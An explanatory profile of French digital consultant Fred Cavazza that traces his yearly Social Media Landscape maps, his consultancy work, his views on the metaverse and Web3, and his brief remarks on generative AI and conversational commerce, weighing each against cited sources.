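# Fred Cavazza: French digital consultant and blogger, from social media to generative AI

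## Career in digital agencies and consulting

Fred (Frédéric) Cavazza is a French consultant, trainer and speaker on digital business: online marketing, e-commerce, social media, mobile services and, more recently, artificial intelligence. He has written the blog fredcavazza.net since the 2000s, and in 2008 he began a yearly diagram of social media services, the Social Media Landscape. Marketing and web professionals seem to read him mainly for such overviews, which sort a crowded market into a few groups. Jon Stokes explained the 2012 edition to English-speaking readers, and LesJeudis' *Tour d'horizon des médias sociaux en 2014* relayed a later edition in French.

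A digital agency designs, builds or promotes websites, apps and online campaigns for other companies. Some agencies specialise, such as Usabilis, a French agency that works on how easy digital products are to use. *Interview Interactions Digitales* (Klein, 2017), an interview with Jean-François Nogier of Usabilis, describes how its ethnographers, ergonomists and designers join a project early and specify the product, especially its interface. A digital-strategy consultant advises a company's managers on which digital projects to fund, in what order, and what skills their staff will need, and may build nothing. Most of Cavazza's documented work is this kind of advice.

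The terms "Web 2.0" and "digital transformation" recur throughout his career. "Web 2.0" was the mid-2000s name for websites where users publish, share and comment, whereas earlier sites mostly offered pages to read. *Le succès du web 2.0*, a French history of the term, links it to a conference in October 2004 and to Dale Dougherty, who in 1993 had created the first website to carry advertising. "Digital transformation" means reworking a company's methods, skills and services around digital tools. For example, a bank that already has its loan forms online starts a transformation when it retrains its branch staff and changes how it approves loans.

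### Consulting work

The fullest outline of Cavazza's career is in Eventible's *Top Rated Speakers*, a directory for conference organisers. It lists a master's degree in marketing, more than two decades in the digital industry and two books, *Social Business* and *Internet mobile*. It gives his current post as managing director and co-founder of the consultancy SYSK, but doesn't name any employer before SYSK or date any of his posts. The entry is unsigned and reads like text Cavazza supplied, so its claims probably rest on his own word.

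That applies to the client list as well, which is long:

- in banking and insurance, BNP, Crédit Agricole, Caisse d'Epargne, AXA and Macif;
- in retail and consumer goods, BHV, Leroy Merlin and L'Oréal;
- in the press, L'Express and Ouest-France;
- in industry, telecoms and technology, Renault, Orange, Google and Adobe.

Eventible describes Cavazza's work for every company on its list as help with digital transformation, so the list doesn't show whether he gave a single lecture or completed a two-year assignment. Google's inclusion matters because Cavazza also writes about its services for readers who buy advertising on them.

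The slides of Cavazza (2010), whose file name suggests a talk on 1 October of that year, illustrate his advice. They cover innovations in e-commerce: shopping on smartphones, social shopping, and "rich commerce", meaning shop pages with added media, touch controls and sound. He warned that retailers adopting rich commerce would have to fit the new modules into their existing sales platforms and pay to produce and manage the media. They would also have to consider whether the modules would last long enough to earn back their cost.

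By 2014 he had written a book in French on social media and was telling companies to slow down. Cavazza (2014) argued that the worst thing a brand could do was let an outside agency run social media in its name, asking, "Would you outsource your sales team?" He wanted companies to learn the field themselves and follow a simple plan, one action at a time. He also warned them against chasing fans and followers because Facebook and Twitter had become paid media, a Facebook fan was not necessarily a customer, and a small firm could not match the content budgets of the largest brands. He thought such a firm would do better to stay close to its customers and talk about subjects it knew.

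In *Social Media Landscape 2017*, Cavazza (2017) complained that clients spent too little on social media. He described meeting many who professed a deep belief in it but gave it only 5 to 10 percent of their advertising budget. He proposed that if customers spend half their free time on social media, half the budget should go to making and distributing content there. For the clients he had in mind, this would have meant raising the share five- to tenfold. The rule is easy to remember, but his argument for it is weak. Time spent on a service shows where an advertisement could reach people, but it is weak evidence of whether they will buy anything, and Cavazza offered no sales figures. As a social media consultant, he also had a commercial interest in companies taking it more seriously. His underlying point, that budgets lag behind audiences when people move from television to phones, does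 not depend on the exact percentage.

### SYSK

Public descriptions of SYSK are brief. *Cédric Deniaud*, an interview published by the workplace messaging company Talkspirit, introduces Deniaud as the founder of the consulting firm The Persuaders and of the "SYSK corporate accelerator". The interview does not mention Cavazza, but Eventible lists him as a co-founder of SYSK, so Deniaud is probably the other founder, or one of them. Neither source gives a founding date. "Accelerator" usually means a programme that funds and coaches start-ups, but here it seems to mean a firm that helps established companies change faster.

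Deniaud's account of how he works comes closest to describing SYSK's services, although he doesn't expressly speak for the firm. He thinks companies wrongly start with a fashionable technology, run a series of trials and learn little from them, while most employees never find out why management chose it. When a client asks him for a digital strategy, he first proposes a broader vision of the business in which digital tools might play a part.

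He then assesses what he calls the digital maturity of the organisation, its departments, and individual managers and employees. Training is based on that assessment. Everyone learns the same basics, and the rest varies by job, because a buyer and a programmer need different skills. Deniaud compares this with school, where pupils learn something, understand it and then apply it. He told Talkspirit that employers often skip to the last step and tell people to use a new internal network without explaining what it is for. He would like fewer trainers, more coaches, and a larger role for human resources departments, provided they understand the company's strategy.

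Cavazza gave brands similar advice in 2014. Both men want the client's own staff to acquire the knowledge and are wary of activity for its own sake. The advice is sensible, and it also benefits people who sell guidance and courses. Cavazza's teaching now includes generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request.

### Talks and La Brigade du Web

Sources give a date or an event for only a few of his speaking engagements. Eventible describes him as an international speaker but lists only one past talk, at the B2B Rocks conference in 2022.

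He also speaks as a member of La Brigade du Web, a group founded by Annie Abela that works in business-to-business influence, in which specialists with an audience in their field help companies reach it. According to All4Customer's *Conferences & workshops organized by LA BRIGADE DU WEB*, a listing from a Paris trade show, the group has no employees and consists of eight independent experts under a partnership agreement. Cavazza and Fabrice Frossard are its two specialists in innovation and technology. Another All4Customer listing, which carries the dates 24 to 26 March 2026, lists him as a speaker in a session on companies' online presence.

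In that second listing, the group presents itself as an agency that creates social media content for businesses and manages their visibility. This is slightly at odds with Cavazza's 2014 warning against handing social media to an outside agency. He may have changed his mind in the twelve years since, or he may see a difference between an expert who writes about a company and an agency that speaks in its name. The group also names Orange, Engie, SNCF, Publicis and Adobe as clients in the listing, but only Orange and Adobe appear on Cavazza's own list.

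## The blog and its yearly map of social media

Cavazza publishes the Social Media Landscape on his blog, fredcavazza.net, with commentary on the year's changes and advice for brands. He doesn't say in these posts when he started the blog. The earliest entry with a known date is from 18 March 2008, and its title refers to a forecast about social networks by Forrester, a market research company. *Les réseaux sociaux numériques* (Stenger and Coutant, 2010) lists this entry among the web pages consulted, along with the first edition of the diagram and an October 2008 post about Facebook. Stenger and Coutant were researchers at the University of Poitiers studying social networks, so their selection is a poor guide to what else he was writing about.

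He wrote the commentary in French and English, and the English posts link to the French ones. At least one French edition appeared at a different address. Pearltrees' *Panorama des médias sociaux 2012*, a collection of saved links, lists that year's edition at mediassociaux.fr with the date 20 February 2012. A similarly named site, mediassociaux.com, had posts about social media by August 2008 and is also on Stenger and Coutant's list. These were probably sister sites of the main blog, although neither list names their owner.

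### The term "social media"

When Cavazza published the first edition on 19 May 2008, the term in its title, "social media", was still fairly new. According to Bizannes (2008), it began as a marketing word, which put people off using it, and only became established in 2008, helped by news events, new products and an election. The consultant Drew Benvie told Bizannes that the public relations and media industries had been looking for a name in 2005 and 2006, as social networks were becoming mainstream.

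Cavazza gradually broadened the meaning of "social media". By his later account, it was one category of the web in 2008. Cavazza (2013) declared that the web and social media were the same thing, and a year later he wrote that social media had dissolved into "one global social web". In 2017 he concluded that "social media is media". The broader meaning makes the term less useful for deciding which services belong in a diagram.

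Stenger and Coutant had already complained that "social media" was as vague as "Web 2.0". They called it a pleonasm, since it is hard to say what a non-social medium would be, and wanted a separate, narrower term for sites like Facebook. The distinction has not caught on, and Vie publique's *Tous influencés par les réseaux sociaux* (2025), an official French publication, still uses "social networks" and "social media" interchangeably.

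Cavazza (2016) defines social media as online services for publishing and sharing content, exchanging messages, hosting conversations, collaborating and bringing people together, for private or professional purposes. He sets no minimum audience or other test for inclusion. In practice he seems to choose services that are popular or typical of their kind, and he admits to shortening the list.

### The 2014 edition

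Cavazza (2014) puts Facebook, Twitter and Google+ at the centre of the diagram because users of each can publish, share, discuss and build a network. Twitter had a much smaller audience than Facebook, but he thought press coverage gave it an equivalent reach. He places six mobile apps beside these platforms: WhatsApp, Snapchat, Tango, WeChat, Line and KakaoTalk. He chose them as the most popular of a new wave of apps that had gained hundreds of millions of users in a couple of years. He saw Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp as evidence of how seriously investors took these apps.

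He sorts the other services by what people do with them:

- publishing, with blog platforms such as WordPress and Medium, and wikis such as Wikipedia;
- sharing, with YouTube for videos, Flickr and Instagram for photos, and Spotify for music;
- discussing, with Quora, Reddit, Skype and the messaging apps that are not at the centre, such as Telegram;
- networking, with LinkedIn and Viadeo for professional contacts, VKontakte for a general audience, and dating services such as Tinder.

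A furniture maker with good photographs would look under "sharing" and find Instagram and Pinterest. If it also wanted to answer customers' questions, it would look under "discussing".

Earlier editions had presented the uses as a cycle, but Cavazza now presented them as a line because fewer and fewer people wanted to publish anything. He thought most people were looking for light content to pass on to start a quick conversation. It is unclear how much the drawing itself changed, since he wrote in 2016 that he had been using a circle for four years. The outline may have stayed round, with only the order of the uses changing.

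The 2014 edition also includes companies that were investing in social platforms, including media companies such as AOL and France's Webedia, commerce companies such as Amazon and Japan's Rakuten, and technology companies such as China's Tencent. Rakuten had invested in both Pinterest and the messaging app Viber, and Webedia had taken over the blog platform Over-Blog. Cavazza did not attempt a full chart of such deals because he thought it would be too complicated.

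In this post, Cavazza advises brands to keep social media in-house and not to chase followers, which hardly depends on the diagram. He also tells managers not to be intimidated by usage statistics. He refers readers to his French book on social media without giving its title. Of the two books listed in his Eventible profile, *Social Business* fits better than *Internet mobile*.

In 2013 he had drawn a different lesson from a similar list of services, which was that brands should use several platforms. He argued that Facebook tended to drown out companies smaller than Red Bull or Nike, which he estimated were 99 percent of brands. He also expected Facebook to keep raising its prices under pressure from shareholders. A company could follow both sets of advice if it had enough staff to learn several services properly, but small firms rarely do.

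### Changes between editions

Cavazza wrote in 2016 that he had published a new version of the map every year since 2008. But his 2013 list of past editions includes 2008, 2009, 2011 and 2012, and not 2010. He may have skipped that year or just left out the link. He also mentioned a 2015 edition in the 2016 post, and the series continued until at least 2017. He said he usually published the map in May, although the French edition of 2012 came out in February.

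Cavazza later said the first edition already covered publishing, sharing, discussing and networking. It also included "livecast" services, which broadcast live video, and in 2016 he noted their return with Periscope.

In the 2013 edition, Cavazza kept those four uses and dropped "Playing", "Buying" and "Localization". Social games had moved off the big platforms, the location-sharing app Foursquare was slowly declining, and he said the sellers of social shopping tools hadn't delivered what they promised. He also added more foreign services, mainly Asian ones. Foursquare returned to the map in 2016, under sharing, and in 2017 he told advertisers that social commerce was here to stay, though he gave it no category of its own.

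In 2016 he changed the diagram's shape to a hexagon and expanded it from four uses of social media to six. He separated messaging from public conversation because messaging had grown. Facebook's two messaging services, Messenger and WhatsApp, were carrying 60 billion messages a day, three times as many as SMS. He also gave workplace tools such as Slack and Yammer a place, since smartphones were blurring the line between work and private life. He dated the arrival of "professional social platforms" to the 2015 edition, but LinkedIn was in the diagram by 2013, so he presumably meant these workplace tools. He called the result "very cumbersome" and thought this suited the subject.

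Cavazza (2017) went back to a circular map and removed the Asian platforms because, he said, the Chinese ones in particular served a single country. A year earlier he had defended including them as a reminder that social media was more than Facebook and Google. The additions included Mastodon, a decentralised network, and webmail services such as Gmail and Outlook. Including email makes the category so broad that it could cover almost any communication service. The 2017 text also describes Ning, Nextdoor and Houzz as dating services, which is probably an editing slip, since Cavazza had listed them as niche social networks the year before.

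Several services changed places along the way:

| Service | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumblr | Sharing | Publishing | Publishing, as a hybrid | Publishing, as a hybrid |
| MySpace | Sharing | Sharing | Publishing, as a hybrid | Publishing, as a hybrid |
| WhatsApp | Discussing | Centre | Messaging | Messaging |
| WeChat | Discussing | Centre | Messaging | Removed |

WhatsApp changed categories as messaging grew. Tumblr's changes have more to do with how the map sorts services. People use Tumblr both to publish and to share what others have published, so it fits either category.

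### Rival maps and reuse

Cavazza was not the first to draw such a map. Solis, in *Introducing The Conversation Prism*, credits Robert Scoble and Darren Barefoot with the Social Media Starfish of 2007. Solis and the designer Jesse Thomas then made the Conversation Prism, which charts online conversations and the networks that carry them. Poynter (2008) dates it to 5 August 2008, eleven weeks after Cavazza's first edition, and notes that Solis and Thomas had to correct obvious omissions such as Wikipedia. Cavazza recommended the Conversation Prism to his readers in 2014, as a more exhaustive list, and again in 2016.

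Cavazza lets others reuse his diagram under a Creative Commons licence, and people began sharing the first edition within three weeks. Social Media Today's *Panorama des medias sociaux* (8 June 2008) reposts an image that La Fabrique de Blogs had put on the photo site Flickr, with the caption "N'ayez pas peur!!" ("Don't be afraid!!") and the address of the original. According to LesJeudis, the 2014 edition divides social media into three groups, whereas Cavazza names four uses. The three groups may be the large platforms, the mobile apps and everything else, since his text covers them in that order.

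People reposted the diagram, but this does not show that it helped anyone choose a service. Stenger and Coutant thought that this kind of writing circulated only among professionals, who used it partly to establish their field as legitimate.

### How well the categories hold up

Stenger and Coutant list the diagram without analysing it, and criticise marketing consultants as a group. They found that consultants sorted services by intuition and example, and added categories with each new site. They also pointed out that consultants earn their living from the market they describe, so they have an interest in presenting it as lively and unavoidable. Cavazza only partly fits the criticism about adding categories, since he removed three in 2013 before adding two by 2016. The criticism about intuition fits him better, because he gives no rule for choosing one use for a service that has several.

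Stenger and Coutant examine his October 2008 post on Facebook, which they identify only in a footnote. As they summarise it, Cavazza explained what he saw as Facebook's failure by comparing the site to a duck, which can fly, swim and run, but not as well as an eagle, a fish and a jaguar respectively. Facebook likewise let people blog, share photos and make professional contacts, but specialised sites did each of these better. Stenger and Coutant doubted that Facebook had failed, and approved of a reader's comment that ducks still exist. By November 2009 Facebook was reporting more than 325 million active profiles. By 2014 Cavazza had reversed his argument, putting Facebook at the centre of his map because of the wide range of functions he had once seen as its weakness.

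There is a more general problem with maps of this type. Le Roux, Stenger and Thébault (2016), in *Typologie et cartographie des médias sociaux sous l'angle des usages*, argue that giving each platform a single use can hide the others, and that a list of functions shows what people are supposed to do on a service, which may not be what they actually do. They questioned 422 people, a representative sample of the French population, about eight platforms, using statements such as "I use it to stay in touch with my friends". The answers produced four groups:

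- Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat, which people used for friendship and self-presentation;
- LinkedIn and Viadeo, which they used for work;
- YouTube and Dailymotion;
- Twitter, on its own.

In his edition of the same year, Cavazza put Facebook at the centre, Snapchat under messaging, and Instagram and YouTube under sharing. He thus separated three services that people used for similar reasons, and grouped Instagram with YouTube, which they used quite differently. The survey is coarse, since it covers few platforms and its questions about interests lean heavily towards work. But a brand choosing between Instagram and YouTube would learn more from it than from Cavazza's "sharing" category.

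In the survey, only 12 percent of Facebook users and 28 percent of Twitter users agreed that they used the service to communicate with brands, while 46 and 67 percent used it to follow a brand's news. Cavazza was probably right that small firms should talk to customers about subjects they know, but most of those customers were not looking for a conversation.

The map's categories do not show how large a service is or who owns it. In 2016 Facebook and Twitter both stood at the centre, though Cavazza estimated that Facebook's audience was about five times larger. Facebook also owned Instagram and WhatsApp. A brand that followed his 2013 advice to diversify could have chosen Facebook from the centre, Instagram from sharing and WhatsApp from messaging, and still depended on a single company.

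Google+ was his clearest misjudgement. In 2013 he cited a ranking that put it second among social networks, and in 2014 he described it as a layer of Google "from which no one can escape", because people met it when they searched, watched YouTube or used an Android phone. Two years later he called it a failure. He had shown that Google could put the service in front of people, but not that they wanted to use it. He still kept Google at the centre of the map, now as a company, because of YouTube, Blogger and its other properties. This changed his criterion, since in 2014 he had justified the centre by what users could do on each platform. He judged WhatsApp better. In 2013 he listed it among the previous year's winners, with over 200 million monthly users, and by 2017 he put the figure above 1.2 billion.

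## From social media to generative AI

In April 2017 Cavazza was still writing about social platforms. He said they had overtaken the web, which he had not expected when he drew the first Social Media Landscape, and he called Facebook the dominant medium of the century. By 2022 he and SYSK were drawing maps of the metaverse, a loose name for virtual worlds that people enter through avatars. Generative AI came later, and his views on it are much less well documented than his views on the metaverse. His long article and interview on the metaverse don't mention generative AI, and his clearest recorded statement about it is a short, undated post on X.

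### The metaverse

The metaverse became fashionable after Facebook changed its strategy and renamed itself Meta in 2021. Cavazza (2023) gave his fullest assessment of it in *Quel est le réel potentiel du métavers ?*, published that June in an issue of the French journal *Enjeux numériques* devoted to metaverses. He defined the metaverse as an immersive medium in which people play and socialise through avatars, in virtual environments that persist after they log off. He thought no technology subject had been more talked about in 2022, though press enthusiasm had since faded. He did not consider it the future of the web or a disruptive technology.

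He was suspicious of the idea because it came from science fiction novels such as William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) and Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992), and he found it odd to plan this century's digital services around books from the last one. He also remembered the excitement over the virtual world Second Life some fifteen years earlier. He compared a picture of it with one of Decentraland, a newer world built on a blockchain, and judged the experience very similar. But he hesitated to call it the same mistake again because Facebook had changed direction and many brands were already advertising in virtual worlds.

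As with social media, he sorted the services, this time by their prospects:

- viable and established: online games such as Fortnite, Roblox and Minecraft, and simulation tools for industry;
- overrated: decentralised worlds such as Decentraland, and virtual meeting tools from Facebook and Microsoft;
- very promising: games such as Star Citizen, where players run parallel social and economic lives, and avatar apps such as ZEPETO, which announced 250 million users;
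- innovative but unproven: virtual "sandboxes" such as Meta's Horizon, and virtual training.

The Social Media Landscape showed brands what each service was for. In this list, Cavazza also makes a forecast for each group. But he doesn't say how he decided between "very promising" and "unproven", and the only audience figure he gives for a service in these groups comes from the company that runs it.

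He was firmest about the single, free, universal metaverse of films like *Ready Player One*, which he thought would probably never exist. Even in ten years, he thought, the conditions for it would not be in place. Part of his case was that studios build their worlds with incompatible rendering engines, such as Unreal Engine and Unity. A studio can sometimes import a 3D model from elsewhere, but adapting it takes a great deal of work. Forcing the worlds to work together would also reduce them to the few features they share, which would make them dull. OpenSimulator, an open standard for virtual worlds, had attracted few people in almost twenty years.

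His commercial argument is stronger, since better software would not remove the obstacle. A publisher that makes its money selling virtual items has no reason to admit items that players bought from a competitor. Cavazza compared this to restaurants not letting customers drink their own wine. Some restaurants allow it for a corkage fee, and a publisher could in principle do the same, but this would fall well short of the free movement of goods that enthusiasts imagined.

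He also pointed to the cost of equipment. By his figures, 95 percent of adults in France had a smartphone, 20 percent a connected watch and barely 5 percent a virtual reality headset. A headset cost more than €500, on top of the phones and computers that people already replaced regularly. This is a good argument against a metaverse that requires a headset, but a weak one against the metaverse as he defined it. He said that most of the activity took place on smartphones, which numbered more than five billion, compared with 250 million games consoles.

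He concluded from the importance of phones that Meta had lost the race before it started, because Google and Apple controlled the devices, the operating systems and the app stores. He was more positive about Meta in power.xyz's *The Metaverses challenges by Frédéric Cavazza*, an undated interview that seems to be from about 2022. He said the company had a clear head start, with three billion captive users and $10 billion for research and development. He also admired Meta for transforming itself at the height of its success, which market leaders usually avoid because their existing business is profitable and shareholders expect dividends. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been weighing money and audience in the interview and control of the device in the other text. He treats the price of headsets as a serious barrier in both.

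Cavazza's estimates of the metaverse's audience depend on how he defines it. He told power.xyz that it could not reach close to a billion people in the short or medium term unless the definition was broadened to include online games. His 2023 definition includes them, and most of the "hundreds of millions" of users he cites come from games. Someone who used "metaverse" to mean virtual reality could accept all his figures and still conclude that hardly anyone used it.

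He expected people to come to virtual worlds for novelty and escape. He said they had already explored practically every possible use of phones, though chatbots have since added another.

His advice to brands was close to what he had told them about Facebook in 2013. He said they couldn't really escape their dependence on the large platforms, but virtual worlds were worth exploring because no one had a monopoly there yet. The interviewer cites an earlier article in which he argued that brands entering these worlds were betting on becoming better known rather than on making a profit.

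The 2023 article ends with a weaker argument. Cavazza predicted that television, radio, the press and cinema would lose the most as digital leisure grew, and thought this explained why the media gave a distorted picture of the metaverse. But he complains that this picture is utopian, and media companies that feared a competitor would have little reason to oversell it.

### Web3 and cryptocurrency

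Web3 is a proposed version of the web in which services run on blockchains, shared records that no single company controls. SKEMA Publika's *Metaverse*, from the business school SKEMA, reproduces a table by Cavazza and SYSK that compares it with the two earlier stages of the web. Five of its thirteen rows give the idea:

| | Web | Web 2.0 | Web3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | Portals | Social media | Micro media |
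| Authors | Publishers | Influencers | Creators |
| Audience | Visitors | Subscribers | Donors |
| Databases | MySQL | NoSQL | Blockchain |
| Messaging apps | ICQ | WhatsApp | Discord |

Social media, his main subject since 2008, is now in the middle column, as something a later stage is replacing. Some entries in the last column need a blockchain, such as the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members make decisions through shared code and tokens. Others have no connection with blockchains. Discord is an ordinary company that runs its own servers, and creators were taking donations long before Web3. The column works better as a list of what was new at the time than as a description of a single system.

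Cavazza also put the metaverse under Web3 in this table, but when power.xyz asked whether video games and crypto could be reconciled, he said he saw no way to do it. He thought crypto would remain a niche for speculators, collectors and DAOs. He considered digital wallets laborious and intimidating, and cited an Ipsos survey in which barely 8 percent of the French population used crypto. He also estimated that investors kept only about half of their profits after exit costs and tax, and said that intervention by the European Union or the tax authorities would probably limit growth further.

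He was more favorable to NFTs, tokens that certify ownership of a digital item, than to the metaverse. He considered the metaverse an old idea brought up to date, but told power.xyz that the NFT "has no equivalent in the history of digital uses". He still expected the market to be small. He thought artists could earn extra income from NFTs and Nike had good reason to sell them because its customers already included collectors, but he did not think they suited every brand.

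He suggested that governments should introduce official digital currencies as a first step towards bringing crypto to a wider public, and gave Brazil's Pix as an example. The example does not fit well because Pix is a system for instant payments in ordinary Brazilian money. Its success shows that people like fast, cheap transfers, but it is little evidence of whether they want a new currency.

By June 2023 the crypto market had collapsed, and Cavazza cited the collapse as a warning. He wrote that blockchain services and the metaverse had real potential but faced too many constraints to be used on a large scale.

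### Generative AI and conversational commerce

Interest elsewhere in French business was also shifting towards generative AI. *Les métavers* (2024), a report by Cigref, an association of large French organisations, described generative AI as the new major trend. The entry *intelligence artificielle générative* in the dictionary of the OQLF, Quebec's French-language office, distinguishes generative AI, which produces content, from predictive AI, which forecasts results.

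*Frederic Cavazza*, a profile on Mesh, a service for managing personal contacts, reproduces a post by Cavazza on X. He writes that the generative AI revolution is under way and is bringing great upheavals, and gives the example of conversational commerce, which he describes as using a chatbot instead of a search engine to find and buy a product. But he adds that large language models (LLMs), which run such chatbots, are not reliable. The post ends with a link and contains no evidence of its own. Mesh gives no date for it, but the other post in the profile is about the CES technology fair of January 2025, so the two may be from around the same time.

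"Revolution" is a stronger word than Cavazza used for the metaverse, which he had refused to call even an innovation. As before, he names a new use, sees its potential, and then raises a practical obstacle. His interest in shopping goes back at least to his 2010 slides on e-commerce.

He does not explain in the post what he means by "not reliable", but the way an LLM works suggests one answer. Bouchard (2026), in slides for a training session in Montpellier, describes two stages. In training, a computer finds statistical patterns in a large body of data and stores them in the model as parameters. In inference, the model generates an answer from those patterns and the user's typed request, or prompt. Bouchard recommends such models for exploration and help with decisions, where the data are repetitive and similar, but is warier of them where the data are rare or complex or where the user needs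 the truth.

A shopper who asks what to look for in a first tent wants to explore, and an answer that resembles thousands of earlier buying guides will probably do. Someone who asks whether a replacement pump fits a particular 2014 dishwasher needs one fact, which may appear on very few pages. A chatbot can improve its answer by looking up the manufacturer's page first, but it still has to find the right page and read it correctly.

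Occasional errors also matter more to a shop than to any one customer. A customer with one simple question may well get a correct answer, but the shop has to answer thousands of customers correctly, however they phrase their questions.

His prediction of the upheaval has come true only in part, at least in France. The French competition authority, Autorité de la concurrence (2026), found in July that people could already get product recommendations from AI agents, which some in the industry called "conversational commerce". Agentic commerce, in which software carries out some or all of the purchase, was not yet available on the French market. Cavazza's definition covers both finding and buying products, and only finding was available. Reliability will matter more once agents can also buy, because a customer who receives a bad recommendation can still notice the mistake before paying, whereas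 one whose agent has already bought the wrong product has to arrange a refund.

Unreliable product advice is a commercial problem, and Cavazza's post doesn't mention AI safety or alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend and avoid serious harm. Mesh doesn't list either subject among his areas of expertise. The post also doesn't discuss jobs, AI agents or AI regulation, and his remarks about European rules in the power.xyz interview were only about crypto.

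### AI training

According to Mesh, Cavazza has run sessions on AI for journalism, AI acculturation for schools, and AI adoption in various industries. "Acculturation" is the usual French term for introductory training that makes staff or students familiar with a technology. *Acculturation, intégration et usages créatifs de l'IA en éducation* (Romero, Heiser and Lepage, 2023), a white paper by researchers and educators, uses the term this way for teaching. Such a session for a school might explain what a chatbot does with a prompt and why it can give a wrong answer, without teaching programming.

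Mesh names no school, newsroom or date. Its profile also appears to be machine-written, since it gives his LinkedIn username "as mentioned in the query", a phrase a chatbot would use for the request it received. The sessions are plausible, since Cavazza has trained companies for years, but by his own standard the source needs checking before use.
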